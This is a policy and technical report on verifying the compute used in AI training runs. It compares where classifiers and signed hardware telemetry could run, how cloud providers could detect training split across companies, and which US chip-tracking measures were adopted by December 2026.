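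This reply is convincing for monitoring, but less so for rules that rely on training compute alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that regulators will eventually have to supplement such rules with tests of what models can do. It also cites a warning that simply adjusting thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. For reinforcement learning, regulators would need to decide whether the compute used to generate samples counts. Given INTELLECT-2's division of work, counting it would multiply the run's total compute by five. A verifier could confirm that total only by tracing which of the chips generating samples received their weights from the training pool.

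## Where the classifying software has to run

A classifier can use only the readings that reach the computer it runs on. A classifier on one of the 16,384 chips in Meta's Llama 3 training run would have no access to readings from the others. One in a regulator's office could compare records from many data centers, but the verifier would have to trust whoever sent them.

### Five places for a classifier

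| Place | Information available | Who controls it | How readings could be false | What it reveals about customers | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | One chip's activity, and possibly which chips it exchanges data with | The manufacturer writes it, but the operator holds the chip | Tampering with sensors, keys or firmware | Very little, if only a label leaves the chip | Years of development, and replacing older chips |
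| Node | All chips in one server and the server's own network interfaces | The operator or cloud provider | Software with enough privileges returns invented values | Power and utilization over time | Low with ordinary counters, high with detailed profiling |
| Network switches or taps | Transfers between servers | The operator or provider, or both sides together for a tap | Missing records, or traffic on unmonitored routes | The size and layout of jobs, and possibly their data | Storing and analysing records, installing taps |
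| Cluster manager or cloud provider | Allocation records, the network's layout, and readings from nodes and switches | The provider, which may also be the AI developer | Leaving out chips or jobs, altering records | Who ran each job, how large it was and how long it took | Low for existing records, higher for a tested classifier |
| Outside verifier | Records from several providers, plus its own sensors and inspections | A regulator or treaty body | False or incomplete records from the other levels | Potentially many companies' records in one place | Inspectors, secure channels and perhaps trusted computers |

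Software running below the level of the cluster manager has less information about the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's host processor has access to its local network interfaces but may lack information about the layout of the whole cluster. Network cards and switches receive information only about devices directly connected to them. A classifier on one switch would therefore have much the same problem as a classifier on one chip. LLMPrism avoids this problem by combining records from many switches.

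Operators can already monitor a whole cluster with management software. Nvidia's UFM, for example, covers the network, and its DCGM covers the GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues think such software may be the easiest solution when the operator is friendly, but they doubt that regulators could require it without leaving easy opportunities for tampering. Data centers also use different network layouts and different suppliers' tools, so one system might not work everywhere.

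How much this matters depends on who might be cheating. Rahman and Tajdari consider both a cloud tenant and a hardware operator. A tenant controls its own programs but not the server's operating system or hardware, so a cloud provider can run a classifier on the node and have some confidence in the readings, which could provide strong evidence against the tenant. An operator hiding its own training from a regulator controls all the software on the node and in the cluster manager, so the same classifier could provide almost no evidence against it.

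A node-level classifier also has to add little enough overhead to run all the time. Rahman and Tajdari contrast their nine counters with WAVE, a monitoring proposal that reads more detailed counters through a profiling tool. WAVE adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

### Signed readings and a central decision

These limits suggest that chips should produce readings that can later be proven to have come from them, and that software at a higher level should combine those readings with the network's layout to classify what the hardware is doing.

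O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could sign its readings. The chip creates a private key, which stays inside it, and a matching public key, which the verifier receives in advance. The chip signs each set of measurements with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to check that the measurements came from that chip. Ideally, the chip takes the measurements in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that other software can't read or alter.

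A signature shows that nobody changed a reading after the chip signed it. It doesn't show that the reading was correct in the first place. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three hardware protections that a usable system would need in addition to the classifier:

1. A protected read path, so that the monitoring program gets its values from a source the operator can't alter.
2. An authenticated channel, in which a key rooted in the hardware signs the readings and safeguards prevent the operator from sending old readings again.
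3. Secure boot of the monitoring software, so that the operator can't replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

Their accuracy figures assume trustworthy counters. They didn't build these protections, and describe the remaining task as a hardware security problem.

With many chips, the higher level also needs each reading tied to the device it came from. If the manufacturer keeps a register of public keys, the verifier can check that 16,384 sets of readings came from 16,384 real chips and not from a few chips under different names. Keys could also help with the communication graph. If chips authenticated each other before exchanging data, each could sign a list of its partners. A chip in a ring of 128 would list only two partners, but the verifier could reconstruct the ring by combining the 128 lists.

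Comparing chips' rhythms requires synchronized clocks. A monitor's clock that gains 10 microseconds every second will be 0.86 seconds ahead after a day and a full 6.2-second Llama 3 training step ahead after about a week. Monitors would therefore have to correct their clocks at least daily, and more often if the verifier wanted to compare events within a step. The time source also has to be trustworthy, because an operator who could shift the clocks could make chips working on the same job look unrelated.

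Protection against replay can also show roughly when a chip signed its telemetry. The verifier sends each chip a new random number, and the chip includes it in what it signs. The chip must therefore have signed its reply between the time the verifier sent the number and the time the reply arrived, so the verifier would reject a recording of last month's inference. With one number a minute, the verifier could date each reply to within about a minute. That is precise enough to detect an old recording but not to compare training steps across chips, so the chips still need accurate clocks.

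The amount of data also affects where each part of the work can run. Nine counters of 8 bytes each and a 64-byte signature come to 136 bytes per chip per second, or about 2.2 megabytes a second for 16,384 chips. A central server could easily handle that. An external power probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's, at two bytes per sample, would produce more than 300 gigabytes a second across the same chips, so the node would have to reduce the recordings to a few measures before sending them on.

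### Proving that no chip is missing

An operator can mislead a verifier by sending only some of its readings, even if they are all accurate. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting. For example, 38,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the operator submits readings from only half of them, every signature will be valid, but the reported total will be 5 × 10^25, below the threshold in the US states' laws.

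Partner lists would expose some gaps in the telemetry. If a chip reports exchanging gradients with a device that has sent no readings, the verifier knows that device's readings are missing. But the lists won't include a group of unreported chips that never exchanges data directly with the reported ones.

A verifier could cover that case with checks outside the network, such as comparing the readings with sales records or comparing the building's power use with the total that the chips reported. At about 700 watts each, 19,000 unreported H100s would draw around 13 megawatts when busy, not counting cooling.

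Inspectors could also pick chips at random from the racks and look them up in the register. If 1% of the chips in a building were unregistered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The same sample size would work whether the building held 10,000 chips or 100,000. The inspectors would need access to every room, though, and they'd have to repeat the check because operators regularly replace broken hardware.

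### The case for deciding on the chip

Unlike every other option, classifying software on the chip goes wherever the chip goes. A company that owns its data center has no independent provider to keep records on it, and a smuggler won't send readings to anyone. In both cases, a classification made on the chip might be the only one available.

Classifying on the chip also keeps the detailed data there. Sending out only "training" or "not training" reveals much less than sending a second-by-second record of the chip's power and memory use. Heim and colleagues warn that even some kinds of node-level metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

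A chip could in principle also slow down or stop within seconds of starting a forbidden job. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.15% accurate with 5 seconds of readings and 98.21% accurate with 30 seconds.

However, acting automatically on a classifier's label would be risky. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, about three in every hundred chips serving users would stop in each window. Immediate action suits simpler rules better. O'Gara and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only with a licence that expires after a set amount of computation. The chip doesn't have to recognise training to enforce this. But if each chip's licence allows 2.6 × 10^21 operations, 38,000 chips can use their licences for either a single run of 10^26 operations or 38,000 unrelated jobs.

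Putting the classifier on every chip also gives every operator a copy to study. When Rahman and Tajdari let the evading side examine a classifier's internals, its detection rate ranged from 6% to 100%, depending on the evasion strategy. After retraining, the rate was 43–87% for strategies of this type that it hadn't seen. A verifier could keep a central classifier secret and update it in a day, but updating firmware on chips around the world would take much longer.

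*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates provider records as deployable now and on-chip metering of operations as still needing research. Metering may need little space on the chip. In one design the paper reviews, 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. Time is a bigger obstacle. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread use another four years. Existing performance counters would be quicker to adapt, but chip designers built them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware interfaces.

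These advantages are good reasons to measure, sign and perhaps summarise readings on the chip, but they don't help a verifier find out how large a run is.

### What a cloud provider would do

Cloud providers could begin sooner, since they already hold most of the records. Heim and colleagues give an example of a four-step process:

1. List the hardware configurations on offer that could train a frontier model efficiently.
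2. Collect labelled node and cluster data from jobs run or simulated on each configuration.
3. Set technical thresholds or train a classifier, and test it on those data.
4. For each customer who uses or requests such a configuration, verify the customer's identity, ask what the hardware is for, check the answer with the classifier and investigate unclear cases.

The second step may be the hardest. A one-hour run on 16,384 GPUs takes about 140 times as many GPU-hours as Rahman and Tajdari's entire dataset covers. Providers would probably have to rely on simulations and on customers who openly declare large training runs. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their data.

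Under this process, the provider looks for a mismatch between a customer's declaration and the readings, which is easier than classifying unknown work. If a customer declares a chatbot service, the provider can check that users are sending traffic and that copies of the model aren't exchanging gradients.

The provider's incentives limit how well this process works, and many large providers develop their own models or have close ties to a company that does. Heim and colleagues say that a developer shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by treating its computing as internal. A developer that uses its own computing would be checking itself, so an outside verifier would need to get signed readings or take its own measurements.

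### Work split among providers

A single provider also can't add up work that a customer has divided among several companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this problem, which they compare to splitting up bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. A developer might divide a run into consecutive pieces, run parts of it in parallel or make training look like other work. Their argument that providers could probably detect all three relies on five assumptions:

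- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's size, duration and network use.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- A developer wants to finish within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist propose that a provider check each job against set thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potentially training. The central body then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged enough data. If the total or the speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. For runs of 10^26 operations, they suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations per job, so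 that the pieces of a larger run still get counted.

Seferis and Fist's method is better understood as a way to choose whom to inspect than as a way to identify training, because its thresholds would flag a great deal of ordinary work. They want the speed limit low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years. A run of 10^26 operations over three years averages about 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to 1,100 H100s at full speed. Any customer who used more than that would qualify for inspection, including one who only ran a large chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training and consider a missed run worse.

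The reasoning is strong for a run split into consecutive pieces, because splitting a run over time doesn't reduce the operations it needs. The sum still reaches the threshold if the central body knows that the same customer ran every piece. Detection therefore depends heavily on identity checks, which a developer might try to defeat by using separate companies.

Pieces of a training job that run in parallel are harder to connect. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a large and regular exchange of data, and that a training job shouldn't normally exchange data with the outside world at all. They relied on experiments with only four servers of eight accelerators each. Low-communication training has since gone further. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates and sent them less often, so each sent roughly 4,400 times less data than it would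 have by sending full 32-bit gradients at every step. With the same compression, a model with a trillion weights would still require each site to upload about 27 gigabytes per round. A provider could measure that upload, but it might not stand out at a site that also served users.

A classifier at each site would help, because regular transfers from one site to another would be much more suspicious if the classifiers showed that both were training. Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier partly as something this argument needs, because central totals are of little use if each provider misidentifies the jobs it hosts.

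Seferis and Fist name one case in which their method would fail: parts of a model might train almost independently and exchange almost no data. Hardware attestation might then be necessary. They didn't test the method on real or simulated provider records, so their conclusion that it is "likely feasible" rests on assumptions rather than a measured detection rate.

### Checks between rival states

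An international agreement couldn't rely on providers in each country to report honestly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers states determined to hide violations. This working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews to propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

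Besides looking for patterns that resemble training, the taps and sensors would help check the work an operator declares. A tap that both sides had examined would intercept the data moving between chips so that a trusted computer could compare it with the declared work. With sensors, the verifier would rerun parts of the declared work on separate, secured chips, then check that all the declared work added up to the total computing implied by the power readings. The verifier could then treat any unexplained computing as a problem without having to prove that it was training.

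This accounting has to be precise. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the estimate of its total computing could be wrong by 10%. The operator could hide the work of 10,000 chips within that margin. In 90 days at 34% utilization, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues list modelling workloads and their power use among the unsolved problems.

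Baker and colleagues think features in the chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but a state may not trust chips from a rival's supplier. Inspectors could add some types of external devices to existing hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent both approaches until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They also fail for different reasons than sensors do, so even if an operator falsified every power reading, the engineers who helped could still report it.

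A classifier can't reveal a data center that the verifier doesn't know about, whichever of the five places it runs in. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden facilities as a separate task, to which intelligence agencies and employees could contribute. They also warn that verification could concentrate information and power. Their safeguards include limiting verification to the use of thousands of chips for months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

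### Limiting connections instead of classifying

A regulator could avoid much of the classification problem by making large runs physically difficult. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is the fixed set, in which the manufacturer or installer assembles chips into a pod with fast internal links and very limited bandwidth to the outside. The chips stop working if they detect an unauthorised change.

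At 34% utilization, a pod of 1,000 H100s would take about 9.4 years to perform 10^26 operations but about 11 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the right pod size depends on the threshold in the rule. Pods also have to be large enough for inference. One of DeepSeek's decode groups uses 144 GPUs and would fit easily, but it needs cached data from prefill groups that might be in another pod.

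The other option is a cap on how many chips each chip may connect to, which a regulator can raise or lower. Each chip checks the cryptographic identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. Because chips can form long rings, the cap would have to apply to the whole group, not just to direct partners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and controlling who gets the keys, which could limit group size and protect model weights from theft. The H100 can already encrypt traffic to its host computer, but the faster links between GPUs would probably need similar hardware.

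Both designs have to allow for replacing failed chips. They also become less secure if an operator can compromise even a few devices and use them to connect groups that should be separate. Low-communication training is also a problem because it needs so little bandwidth between pods.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 paper from the verification company Lucid Computing, proposes a way to make such training harder. It would divide a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. A pod might be a rack of 72 GPUs with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. A device at the edge of each pod would limit the pod's traffic to what inference needs. A router would send users' requests to pods at random, so that one pod couldn't reliably pass intermediate results to another. Cameras, secure enclosures and spot checks would protect the equipment.

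Such a pod could hold a model with about 750 billion weights, along with its gradients and optimizer state, at the 18 bytes per weight estimated for Llama 3 and before counting intermediate results. Training a much larger model would require several pods to exchange data constantly over slow connections. But a model the size of Covenant-72B would fit in one pod with plenty of room, and the traffic limit might not stop pods from exchanging its small updates. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier and for entirely new training methods.

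Developers would also lose some flexibility, because web searches and other tools would have to run outside the pods, and fine-tuning or debugging inside them would become difficult. The company hasn't yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it, so its effect on training costs is still unknown.

### What lawmakers and companies had adopted by December 2026

Laws based on training compute still depended largely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, US and UK had no independent technical system for checking those figures. Newer US measures mostly concern where chips are and who can use them.

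The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to locate advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply through inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

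Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. The package also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers.

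The US Commerce Department had already restricted remote access. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* says the department's rules require a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data center that serves countries barred from buying them. The rules took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Because they restrict who the customers can be, a provider can apply them by checking customers' identities, without classifying what those customers run.

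Nvidia went further on 30 November. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as O'Gara and colleagues say a single frontier developer typically uses. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but hasn't announced any penalties.

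The tool's design resembles the division of labour described above. TecnoAndroid explains that a program on each server reads telemetry and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, cryptographic attestation confirms that the components are genuine and their configuration is unaltered. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, work with the tool but lack this attestation. Nvidia presents the tool as a way to monitor performance and verify identity and location, not as a way to identify training. Using it to identify training would also require trustworthy readings and network records showing which chips work together.

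Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would help officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. A bill that Foster plans to introduce in Congress in 2027 may move some control onto the chip. It would require licences for advanced processors, and each processor would have to check its licence before connecting.
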